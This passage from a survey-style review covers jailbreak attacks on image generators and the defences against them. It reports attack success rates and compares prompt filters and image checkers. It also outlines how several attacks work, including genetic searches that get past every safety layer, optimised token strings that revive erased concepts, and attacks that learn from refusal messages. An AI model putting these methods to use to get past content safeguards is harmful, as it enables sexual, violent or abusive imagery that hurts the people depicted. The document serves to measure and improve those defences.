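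FGD-Jail's success rate of 22% on GPT-Image-2 is much higher than RISE's 3.27%, and the difference is hard to explain. Both tests concentrated on nudity, and FGD-Jail had only one picture per prompt. Poor judging is not an obvious explanation, because Q16, one of the two classifiers in the FGD-Jail test, had a precision of 0.80 on RISE's nudity pictures from GPT-Image-2 and so rarely flagged harmless ones. But Q16 may have flagged FGD-Jail's pictures for milder content that RISE's annotators would have called borderline. The moderation setting may also have differed. OpenAI's interface offers a default level and a much more permissive one, and RISE's result is for the default.

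### Why harmful text has much higher rates

The largest gap is between RISE's results for nudity and the results for harmful text inside pictures. Etch succeeded 65.57% of the time on average across seven models and two sets of requests, with a maximum of 91%, and TYPO did better.

Judging errors probably explain little of this gap. GPT-4o, the judge for Etch, agreed with human volunteers on 92.5% of pictures. If that rate holds for all pictures, errors could have raised the average by at most 7.5 percentage points, from about 58% to 65.57%. Even if GPT-4o's precision had been as low as Gemini's for violence on Nano Banana 2 (0.38), Etch's rate would still have been about 25%. Judging text is also easier. The kappa between GPT-4o and the volunteers was 0.85, well above the values for RISE's annotators, although the studies used different versions of kappa.

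The number of attempts doesn't explain it either. Etch used at most two rounds of changes, while RISE used three pictures per prompt and a long search beforehand.

The difference in content is a better explanation. Companies have worked on blocking nudity for years, but most image checkers look for harmful scenes rather than harmful writing. Etch's requests came from collections written for chatbots, on subjects such as cybercrime, theft and defamation, and 19% to 34% of them succeeded without any disguise. The subject makes a large difference even with the same attack and service. RISE's success rates on GPT-Image-2 were nearly ten times as high for hate as for nudity.

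Definitions of success also differ. RISE counted only explicit violations, not borderline pictures. Ying and colleagues required the model to write a harmful response of its own instead of copying words from the prompt. Such a response may still not be accurate or complete enough to help a criminal, so a stricter test of usefulness would probably lower the rates for text.

The best available comparison is on GPT-Image-2, which both RISE and TYPO tested. It was RISE's hardest target for nudity, yet TYPO's requests for text succeeded more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the model's safeguards are much weaker against disguised requests for text than for nudity. Measuring the difference properly would require running one attack on both kinds of content, with human judges and the same number of attempts for each.

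### Results for models that no longer exist

DALL·E 3 appears in more of these studies than any other commercial system, but nobody can repeat most of the tests. OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 14 November 2025 and removed it from its API on 12 May 2026, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models. Notebookcheck reported that DALL·E remained available in ChatGPT until 30 August. RISE's success rate of 13.33% for nudity is for DALL·E 3, which OpenAI had withdrawn by the time the paper came out.

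Other results are going out of date just as quickly. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of GPT Image 1 for 23 October 2026, GPT Image 1.5 for 1 December 2026, and GPT-Image-2, RISE's strictest target, for 10 February 2027, less than ten months after its release. Some web interfaces disappear even sooner. *PC²* tested political prompts in ChatGPT with GPT-5, but that version was no longer publicly accessible when the results were written up.

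Results for an old model can still be informative if its successor uses similar safeguards. OpenAI says the safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5 have the same foundations as those for version 2.0, with some additions. But newer models aren't necessarily safer. Kern (2026) says in the Swiss news report *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that newer models may be even more vulnerable to requests for nude pictures. In RISE's published results, the newest OpenAI model had the lowest rate for nudity but a much higher rate than DALL·E 3 for violence and self-injury.

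## Filters on prompts and pictures, and how services combine them

Whether a disguised request works depends on the filters that check it. Filters that catch more harmful requests often block more harmless ones too, and the largest filter models are also slow. Commercial services combine several filters, which helps most when a disguise that gets past one is still likely to be caught by the next.

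### What different prompt filters miss

Checking a prompt against a word list takes about a millisecond, and the operator can always find out why a prompt was blocked. But the list misses any wording that nobody added to it. Adding more words soon blocks honest users, because they need many of the words that are left to add.

A trained classifier works best on the kinds of harm in its training examples. Classifiers built on BERT can miss a word when one letter is changed, and fluent rewording such as PromptTune's also gets past many classifiers.

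A language-model filter can follow a written policy, which a company can change without retraining the model. It handles unusual spellings and paraphrases better, but it is weak on negation, metaphor and descriptions that seem harmless until the picture is made.

Jin and colleagues, whose benchmark compared five attacks under the same conditions, also tested the filters separately. They used 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 harmful prompts in nine categories and 2,000 prompts from MMA-Diffusion. The table shows the share of each group that each filter flagged. The two middle columns are calculated from the published scores for each category.

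| Filter | All harmful prompts | Ordinary harmful prompts | MMA-Diffusion prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 16.7% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 45.7% | 96.7% | 2.2% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 76.8% | 95.9% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 43.8% | 29.8% | 70.1% | 0.1% |
| Google's moderation tool | 75.9% | 73.6% | 80.2% | 9.6% |
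| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 79.0% | 93.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 69.1% | 90.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 89.5% | 93.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 84.1% | 91.4% | 28.7% |

"With examples" means the researchers included sample prompts in the model's instructions. They tested these models in 2025, and current language models would probably do better. The differences between types of filter are more likely to last than the exact scores.

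The DistilBERT classifier caught nearly all of MMA-Diffusion's prompts but fewer than half of the ordinary harmful ones. MMA-Diffusion's prompts are sexual, and the classifier seems to have learned mostly to recognise sexual content. It caught 76% of the ordinary sexual prompts but only 23% of those about illegal activity. A similar classifier built on DistilRoBERTa caught 68% and 3%. A service that tested such a filter only on nudity would greatly overestimate how well it catches harmful prompts in general.

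MMA-Diffusion was also the only source of disguised prompts in this test, and its strings are unusually easy to spot. GPT-4o-mini caught 93% of them, but a high score against one kind of disguise is weak evidence of how well a filter handles others. In the researchers' separate comparison of attacks, GPT-4o-mini filtered prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and at least 57% of DACA's prompts got past it.

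About half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts were versions with the non-dictionary words removed. GPT-4o caught 99.1% of the originals but 87.5% of the cleaned versions, so the odd fragments had evidently helped it recognise the attack. The DistilBERT classifier's rate fell less, from 98.2% to 95.2%. ShieldGemma, the language-model filter in the FGD-Jail experiments, let through about a third of the prompts with such fragments, so language models differ considerably in how they treat strange text.

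Llama Guard 3, a language model made for moderation, flagged none of the prompts in the benchmark, harmful or harmless, probably because of a mistake in the set-up. Its underlying scores did distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones to some extent, so a different threshold or way of interpreting its output would have given a better result.

### Filters that use the encoded prompt

A filter can avoid part of the discrepancy between filter and generator by checking the output of the generator's text encoder. If a nonsense word makes the encoder produce a representation of nudity, the filter receives that representation instead of the nonsense word.

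*Latent Guard* (2024) adds a small trained network to the text encoder. The network maps the encoded prompt to a point close to any prohibited concept it contains, even if the prompt uses different words. The filter blocks the prompt if this point is too close to any concept on a list. The operator can add concepts to the list without retraining the network, so the filter is almost as easy to update as a word list.

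*GuardT2I* (2024), by a team that includes some of MMA-Diffusion's creators, uses a language model to translate the encoded prompt back into an ordinary sentence. The system then checks this sentence for prohibited words and compares it with what the user typed. The two should be similar for an ordinary prompt, but the translation of an optimised string tends to reveal the hidden subject. That mismatch is a warning sign even if no prohibited word appears. The operator can also read the translation, which makes the decision easier to check than one based only on a similarity score.

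A later method, *SafeGuider* (2025), uses the vector that the encoder produces for the end-of-prompt marker. This vector summarises the text before it and tends to differ between safe and unsafe prompts. When the method detects an unsafe prompt, it looks for words to remove so that the user still gets a safe picture.

These methods should work best against altered words and optimised strings, because such disguises rely on the encoder recovering the hidden meaning. They have less to detect when the encoded meaning is harmless, as with a prompt for a cup of watermelon juice that will look like something else, or a request spread over several messages.

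The protection against altered words is incomplete, since most of MacPrompt's mixed-language prompts got past Latent Guard. A filter can use the right encoder and still summarise the encoder's output in a way that hides the important part.

The filter also has to match the encoder, so a developer who replaces CLIP with a multimodal language model needs to build a new filter. A company that rents its generator may not have access to the encoder.

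### Catching more requests or annoying fewer users

GPT-4o caught more harmful prompts than any other filter in the benchmark, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, which would have made it unusable at that setting. One possible reason is that it was stricter about copyright. It flagged 88% of the prompts labelled as copyright violations, compared with 56% for GPT-4o-mini, and honest users often name artists or fictional characters.

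False alarms matter more than the percentages suggest because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are prohibited. With the benchmark's rates, the filters would do the following:

| Filter | Prohibited requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 5,426 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 1,362 |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 77 | 661 |
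| DistilBERT classifier | 63 | 220 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 44 | 14 |

Giving GPT-4o-mini examples roughly halves the number of honest users it blocks, but seven more prohibited requests get through. OpenAI's moderation tool almost never blocks a harmless request but misses more than half of the prohibited ones.

Part of this difference comes from the filters' thresholds. Many filters score each prompt and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's moderation tool had the highest AUROC of all the prompt filters, at 0.93, while GPT-4o had 0.68. The moderation tool ranked prompts well but had a high threshold for flagging them. A service that could tolerate more false alarms could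 lower the threshold and catch many more harmful prompts.

Speed also limits the choice of filter. The small classifiers took 17 to 31 milliseconds per prompt, while Llama Guard 3 took 1.4 seconds. Jin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using large language models to write training examples for small classifiers, which could then check every request with little computation. A classifier trained this way might miss the same kinds of prompts as the large model.

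### Image checkers

For the image checkers, the researchers used 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless pictures from ten generators, with labels from people.

| Image checker | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
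| Microsoft's Azure moderation tool | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 4.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o was far better than the rest and, unlike in the prompt test, rarely flagged anything harmless. A finished picture is less ambiguous than a prompt, which may explain some of the improvement. But the harmless pictures came from prompts the researchers chose for being especially mild, so the two tests' false alarm rates are not directly comparable.

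OpenAI's users make 4 billion pictures each week. If nearly all of them are harmless, a checker that wrongly blocks even 2.9% of harmless pictures would block more than 100 million of them a week.

The CLIP-based classifiers, including the Multihead Detector and Q16, missed about half of the harmful pictures. Many studies use these same classifiers to judge whether attacks succeed, and missed violations make an attack look weaker than it is. The opposite error inflated some of the success rates in RISE's tests.

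The 4% figure is for OpenAI's moderation tool, a free service for outside developers that is separate from the safeguards in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), only 6 of the tool's 13 categories apply to pictures, covering sexual content, violence and self-harm. The tool checks for hate, harassment and illegal activity only in text, and has no category for disinformation or copyright.

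That can't be the whole explanation. About 40% of the benchmark's harmful prompts were in the sexual, violent or shocking categories. If the pictures had a similar mix, a tool that worked well on those categories should have caught far more than 4% of them. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because the tool's AUROC for pictures was 0.50, no better than chance. Developers who rely on this tool alone to check pictures get little protection from it.

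Developers who download a checker may have even less information about it. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* names CLIP as the parent model, but fields such as the developer, language and licence contain only "More information needed".

None of the checkers in this test was designed mainly to read writing inside pictures, which takes a different kind of check.

### When layers multiply protection

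Suppose a prompt filter misses a share m_F of violations and an image checker misses a share m_H. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

m_F × m_H

GPT-4o-mini, given examples, missed 23.4% of harmful prompts, and GPT-4o missed 13.6% of harmful pictures. Together they would miss only about 3.2%, but they would also raise more false alarms than either alone. With false alarm rates of 6.7% and 2.9%, about 9.4% of harmless requests would be blocked at one stage or the other.

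In general, misses are not unrelated, and the correct formula is

m_F × P(the checker misses the picture, given that the filter missed the prompt)

If the violations that get past the filter are also harder for the checker to catch, this probability is higher than m_H and the second layer adds less protection.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 contains enough detail to test this. OpenAI ran the same adversarial prompts in two modes. One of them, the thinking mode, reasons about the request before drawing, and OpenAI has trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe one where possible.

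| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt safeguard | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image safeguard | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Expected if misses were unrelated | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| Got past both, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

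Within each mode, the two safeguards came close to the ideal of having unrelated misses. In thinking mode, 58 violations got past both, compared with about 56 expected if the misses had been completely unrelated. The image safeguard caught 76.0% of the violations that the prompt safeguard had missed, almost the same as its overall rate of 76.9%.

The thinking mode is effectively a third layer. Compared with the other mode, it reduced the share of pictures that broke the rules by more than two thirds, but the share that broke the rules and got past every layer hardly changed from 0.87%. That share would have fallen to about 0.26% if the thinking mode's effect had been unrelated to what the safeguards catch. The thinking mode probably removed mostly obvious violations, which the safeguards would have caught anyway. Those that remained were harder to recognise, so both safeguards caught a smaller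 share of them.

The same problem could affect any new layer. A filter that catches 90% of violations by itself may add almost nothing to a system that already stops the same 90%. To find out what a layer adds, a company has to measure how many violations that layer catches that the others miss. OpenAI reports this for the prompt safeguard, which caught 60 violations in instant mode and 49 in thinking mode that the image safeguard would have missed.

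### How one disguise can defeat several layers

OpenAI's test used a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can keep trying new ones. If each of 100 different prompts had an independent 0.87% chance of success, there would be about a 58% chance that at least one would succeed. An attacker who also learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts.

Feedback also makes the layers' misses related, because an automatic search that keeps only the prompts that pass every layer tends to find cases they all handle badly. AnyBreak, for example, rarely got past Stable Diffusion's image checker until the researchers adapted the attack to that type of checker.

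Some harms are difficult for every layer to catch, such as a slogan and a scene that are hateful only in combination. A mildly worded request can also lead to a borderline picture, so toning down the wording may help an attacker pass both the prompt check and the image check. If a company writes one policy for all its filters, they will all share any gap in that policy.

In *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to exploit such overlapping weaknesses. Their starting point was that older attacks usually worked against one kind of defence but mostly failed against several together.

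In the new attack, a language model writes candidate prompts meant to satisfy the requirements of every layer at once. A genetic search scores each prompt on whether it gets past the safeguards and on how harmful the resulting pictures are, then combines and alters the best ones to make new prompts. The attack needs no access to the target's internals.

The researchers tested it on 14 models, including versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney, with 17 safety modules such as prompt filters, image filters and concept-erasure methods. The average attack success rate was 85.6%, which they report as a 73.5% improvement over the best earlier methods. The earlier methods' success rate would be about 12% if the improvement is in percentage points, or about 49% if it is a relative increase.

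An average over so many targets can't be applied to any one service, and attacks in this field have often done much worse when other researchers repeated them. MIND, a more recent attack that also adapts to the target, succeeded less than a quarter of the time against three combined defences. The Transstratal result is good evidence that stacking defences doesn't guarantee security, but weaker evidence of how often such attacks would succeed against a current commercial service.

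Services can also make an attacker's search easier by explaining their refusals. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer using GPT-Image-2 posted an error message that gave the stage of the refusal (the output check) and the category (sexual content). The developer had requested six pictures and received none, and thought the requests were harmless. Such details help honest developers find out what went wrong, but they would also help an attack like MIND, which learns from how a service refuses.

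### What OpenAI and Google say they use

OpenAI publishes more measurements than most companies. It says that one change to the safeguards between ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, released in September 2026, is a combined analysis of the prompt and any uploaded pictures, intended to catch malicious edits. This should help with requests split between text and a second picture, which worked more than half the time on GPT Image 2. OpenAI doesn't report a separate catch rate for the combined analysis.

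In OpenAI's automated test, 1.09% of adversarial prompts to one of the two new models, and 1.41% to the other, led to a prohibited picture that the user would have seen. The rate for version 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that the newer safeguards are better. Version 2.0's rate was nearly double the 0.87% reported on its own card, probably because OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading.

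The table breaks down the results by category for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the model with the lower overall rate, to show where the safeguards are weakest. The last column gives the share of attempts in which a prohibited picture was shown, counting only attempts that the safeguards blocked or should have blocked.

| Category | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
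| Hate | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |

The safeguards missed fewer than one in a hundred cases of sexual content but about one in five cases of wrongdoing. The wrongdoing figure is rough because it is based on about 7 pictures shown and 25 attempts blocked, but the difference is too large to be chance. It fits outside evidence that image safeguards are strongest against nudity.

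Neither card reports how often the safeguards block harmless requests, so the catch rates are hard to judge. A company can always raise its catch rate by blocking more requests. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that model.

Some safeguards act after the picture has reached the user. OpenAI says that for biological risks it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse in past conversations, and sometimes suspends accounts. This can stop someone who makes many attempts, even if no single request looked suspicious enough to block. OpenAI also tested its live safeguard on 772 pictures that broke its biological safety policy. It says the results were comparable to those of its text safeguards, but gives no figures.

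OpenAI uses separate tools against child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes hash matching, in which a program compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Hash matching finds copies of known material but not new pictures, so the company also checks uploads with a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own abuse-image classifier in November.

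Google describes similar measures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the model card for Nano Banana 2, says that internal safety teams helped develop the model and ran evaluations and simulated attacks. The model's product page adds that Google DeepMind filters and labels training data to reduce harmful content, tests for child safety and puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, in every picture. The page's safety statement gives no catch rates.

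Filtering training data is useful because it takes effect before anyone enters a prompt, but a model can still combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful scene. A watermark helps people identify a picture as AI-generated but doesn't prevent a jailbreak. OpenAI now adds SynthID watermarks to its pictures too.

RISE's tests are the best outside comparison of the two companies. OpenAI's model did better than Google's on nudity but worse on hate, so neither company's safeguards are clearly better overall.

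### Mindgard's tests and the limits of patching

When a company learns of a jailbreak, it can block the prompt and similar ones, or improve its check on the finished picture. Three public cases from Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, give some idea of how well these fixes hold up.

In the earliest case, Mindgard found a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised pictures of invented and real people. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company discovered the problem on 1 January, reported it to OpenAI on 28 January and published it on 19 February.

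In June 2026, Mindgard showed a different weakness by slightly altering a prompt that people had been sharing because it produced funny pictures. The altered prompt didn't mention sex or violence or specify any subject, but ChatGPT responded with pictures of injured, dead or bound people, and sometimes nudity. The BBC saw the prompt and some of the pictures but did not publish the wording. It reported, in an article carried by MyJoyOnline, that the chatbot was using GPT-5.4.

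Mindgard first told OpenAI about this in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but the block was easy to get around. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard reported that the prompt still produced concerning pictures after further small changes.

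OpenAI also said it had fixed the earlier problem with sexualised pictures of real people, but the researchers showed the BBC a new picture they had made by another method.

A prompt that names no harmful subject is hard for a prompt filter to catch because the only thing to detect is its resemblance to a known attack, which a small change can remove. If the filter blocks a wider range of similar prompts, it will also block people who are only sharing the joke. A fix to the image checker should last longer because the gore or nudity is in the picture, whatever the user typed.

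The image checker's failure is therefore the more surprising part of the June case. OpenAI's rules prohibit extreme gore but allow exceptions for artistic and other contexts, so the checker may have accepted some of the pictures as fictional scenes. Others may have been among the small share of violations that it misses. Mindgard didn't publish a success rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the prompt worked before or after OpenAI's changes. Mindgard also sells this kind of testing, which gives it a reason to publicise striking examples.

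In July, Mindgard reported that the same technique worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* describes a video of the researchers using it successfully. But when Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard's explanation was that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

Both accounts can be true. If a prompt worked 5% of the time, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, but 100 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one picture. A few refusals after a patch are therefore weak evidence that the patch works, as is one new success that it has failed completely. To measure the patch's effect, a company would need to run many variations of the prompt many times before and after the change.

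The Grok case is also harder to interpret because Grok's rules are looser. SpaceXAI warns users that some inputs may lead to sexual or violent responses, and it didn't answer Axios's request for comment. The pictures were more stylised than ChatGPT's, and some may have been within the company's rules. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the technique could also be adapted to make deepfakes of real people, which would be a much clearer violation.

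## Removing harmful concepts from the generator

A disguised request that gets past the prompt filter does little harm if the generator can't produce the prohibited content, such as nudity, however the request is worded. Developers have tried to prevent generators from producing such content by leaving prohibited pictures out of the training data, steering the generator away from a concept during image generation, and changing its weights after training.

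Even completely removing a concept from the generator may not stop attacks such as PGJ, which ask for something harmless that looks like the harmful content. A generator with the concept of blood removed could still draw a puddle of red paint that looks like blood.

### Filtering the training data

The first versions of Stable Diffusion learned from more than 2 billion captioned pictures from the web, and the developers chose not to exclude the sexual and violent ones. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) showed one effect of this in *Safe Latent Diffusion* by giving the model ambiguous prompts about people's bodies in 50 countries and generating 100 pictures for each. On average, 35% of the pictures contained explicit nudity, but over 75% of those for Japan did. The training data had the same bias. Of the 100 training pictures closest to the prompt about Japan, 90% were explicit, compared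 with an average of 22% across the countries.

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the developers filtered out explicit pictures and trained a new model, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared it with version 1.4 on the I2P prompts. Filtering roughly halved the number of pictures with exposed body parts, from 796 to 417, but users complained that picture quality had suffered. Retraining is also a slow way to fix a problem discovered after training.

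OpenAI removed adult content from the training data for DALL·E 2. In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) counted how many tokens they had to change before a prompt produced a violent picture. The average was 35.5 for DALL·E 2 but only about 5 each for Midjourney and Runway's Gen-2. They attribute the difference partly to the filtered data. But DALL·E 2 also checked prompts and finished pictures, so the test can't isolate the effect of the filtering.

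Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such material from the training data, because a model trained without examples of a concept can't recognise it and steer away from it. In their tests, combining filtered data with steering worked better than either alone.

### Steering away from a concept during sampling

Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, changes the calculation that makes a picture follow its prompt. Besides the noise predictions with and without the prompt, it makes a third, using a text description s of unsafe content, and subtracts a safety term γ:

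ε̃ = ε(z, ∅, t) + α · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, ∅, t) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z, s, t) − ε(z, ∅, t)]

The bracket in the second line is the direction in which the unsafe description would push the picture. The weight μ has a separate value for each element of the latent. It is zero where the prompt isn't pushing the picture towards the unsafe concept, so SLD leaves those parts alone. SLD can also skip the first few steps, which determine the overall composition, and correct only the later ones.

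The researchers defined four strengths. The weakest removes superficial blood but may leave nudity in an oil painting. Given a prompt for a nude person, the medium setting tends to add something like a bikini, and the stronger settings tend to add something more like a dress.

Stable Diffusion generated ten pictures for each I2P prompt, and two classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures as inappropriate. SLD reduced this share to 29% at its weakest setting and 9% at its strongest. The classifiers' false alarm rate was also roughly 9%, so many of the remaining pictures may have been harmless. In a user study, people judged the SLD pictures at least as good as the originals about 63% of the time.

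SLD needs no training, and an operator can adapt it by editing the description of unsafe content. But it is an extra step in the software that runs the generator, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

### Changing the weights

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a protection that would remain in the model after someone downloaded it. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from a statement of what the edited model should do. Let c be the unwanted concept and x a picture. The edited model should produce x less often the more strongly the original model associates x with c:

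P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. A diffusion model predicts noise instead of calculating these probabilities, but its predictions indicate the direction in which a picture becomes more probable. Applying Bayes' rule and rewriting the result as noise predictions gives the training target:

ε_new(z, c, t) ← ε_old(z, ∅, t) − η · [ε_old(z, c, t) − ε_old(z, ∅, t)]

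Here ε_old is the original model, which stays fixed, and ε_new is the copy that ESD trains. The first term on the right is the original model's prediction with no prompt, and the bracket is the change that the concept makes to that prediction. Normal image generation adds a multiple of this change, but ESD trains the copy to subtract a multiple of it, so when the edited model receives the word "nudity", it steers the image away from what the original model would have drawn.

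The method needs only the name of the concept. The partly trained copy produces half-finished pictures of the concept, and the original model makes its two predictions for each picture. The copy then learns to match the target.

The effect depends on which weights the method changes. Cross-attention layers bring information from the prompt into the picture. Changing only these layers works well for erasing an artist's style, because the style disappears when a prompt names the artist and other styles hardly change. To erase nudity, the researchers changed the other layers, so that the erasure would also apply to prompts that never mention nudity.

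ESD reduced the number of I2P pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the model trained on filtered data. Stronger erasure did more damage to pictures of other subjects, as measured by whether a classifier could still recognise ordinary objects in them.

| Strength (η) | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
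| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Whole classes of object were harder to erase cleanly. In ten tests, each erasing one class, the average share of pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. The average for the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. After the researchers erased churches, the model still drew recognisable ones 54.2% of the time, sometimes leaving out only the crosses.

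Later methods change the weights in other ways. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), for instance, calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without training. According to *TEA* (2026), methods that train the model often take a lot of computation and can degrade unrelated images, while training-free methods remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

### Prompts that bring an erased concept back

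The ESD paper claimed that users could not circumvent the erasure even if they had the model's weights. Soon afterwards, four attacks often circumvented it by changing only the prompt.

Ring-A-Bell needs only a text encoder. It takes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether a scene is violent, and averages the differences between their encodings. This average represents the concept without relying on any single word for it. The attack adds the average to the encoding of an ordinary prompt and searches for a string of tokens with a similar encoding. Language-model filters catch most of these odd-looking strings, but the test here is whether the generator responds to them.

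*Prompting4Debugging* needs full access to the protected generator and to an unprotected one. It gives the unprotected model a harmful prompt and looks for a different prompt that makes the protected model predict the same noise. If the two models remove the same noise at each step, they should produce similar pictures. The method turned about half of the test prompts that the safeguards had handled safely into harmful ones.

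The third attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, needs the weights of the protected generator but no second model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, based it on the fact that a diffusion model can also classify pictures. If someone adds noise to a photograph of a church, the model removes the noise more accurately with the prompt "church" than with "dog", so the best prompt serves as a label. The attack takes a prohibited picture x and searches for the prompt c′ that best helps the erased model recover it:

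minimise over c′: the average of ‖ε − ε_erased(x_t, c′)‖²

Here x_t is the prohibited picture with noise ε added. A low value means the model can still reconstruct the picture given the right text.

The Jailbreaking Prompt Attack (JPA) resembles Ring-A-Bell but keeps the original request and puts a few optimised tokens in front of it. In *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024) also ran the other three attacks for comparison. The table shows results for nudity on ESD. The figures come from the paper that introduced each attack, except those for *Prompting4Debugging*, which come from Zhang and colleagues' tests.

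| Attack | Access needed | Original requests | With the attack | With the attack, in Ma and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | A text encoder | 12.63% | 35.79%, or 55.79% with three versions per prompt | 53.30% |
| Prompting4Debugging | The erased generator and an unprotected one | 10.56% | 69.71% | 45.86% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | The erased generator | 10.56% | 76.05% | 51.00% |
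| JPA | A text encoder | 10.56% | 67.16% | 67.16% |

The 10.56% figure for original requests comes from Ma and colleagues, who used 142 prompts, as Zhang and colleagues had. Ring-A-Bell's own test used 95 prompts. The two white-box attacks succeeded much less often when Ma and colleagues repeated them, so their success rates are uncertain. However, all four attacks produced nudity several times as often as the original requests did.

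Optimisation may matter less than it seems. In the JPA experiments, random tokens alone raised the success rate on ESD from 10.56% to 38.03%, though the random method took 29 minutes per prompt, so it presumably made many attempts. JPA with BERT, a model trained only on text, did hardly better, at 40.92%. ESD's protection seems to weaken when a prompt's wording becomes unusual, even if nobody chose the new words carefully.

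UnlearnDiffAtk also recovered erased styles and objects. After Van Gogh's style was erased from a model, a classifier ranked him as the most likely artist for 2% of its pictures without an attack and 32% with one. The success rate rose from 14% to 60% for churches and from 2% to 24% for garbage trucks. Forget-Me-Not, another erasure method, was much weaker. Models treated with it still drew garbage trucks 40% of the time without an attack and 98% with one.

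A handful of extra tokens can't teach a model what a naked body looks like, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The erasure had mainly broken the connection between the usual words and the picture. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things that erasure might do. It might make the model less likely to draw the concept at all, or only interfere with how the prompt guides the drawing. The attacks fit the second explanation better.

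Steering has the same weakness. With SLD at its strongest setting, Ring-A-Bell raised the rate of nudity from 2.11% to 42.11%. SLD subtracts a direction based on a fixed description of unsafe content, and a prompt can apparently produce the same picture using a different direction.

Erasure still made attacks harder. The table shows how often Ring-A-Bell's prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion with ESD, with the original image checker, and with both.

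| Safeguard | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.68% | 96.4% |
| Image checker | 30.53% | 82.8% |
| ESD | 35.79% | 54.0% |
| Both | 9.47% | 49.2% |

For nudity, the two safeguards together did about as well as expected if their failures were unrelated (11.7%). For violence, the image checker contributed little, since it tests only for sexual content. ESD was also much less effective against violence, perhaps because violence covers many different scenes. Even the original violent requests succeeded 42.4% of the time on ESD.

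### Training the erasure against attacks

AdvUnlearn includes attacks in the training by alternating between searching for prompts that bring the removed concept back and training the text encoder to resist them. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ring-A-Bell's prompts produced nudity 94% of the time on the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, 96% with ESD and 1% with AdvUnlearn.

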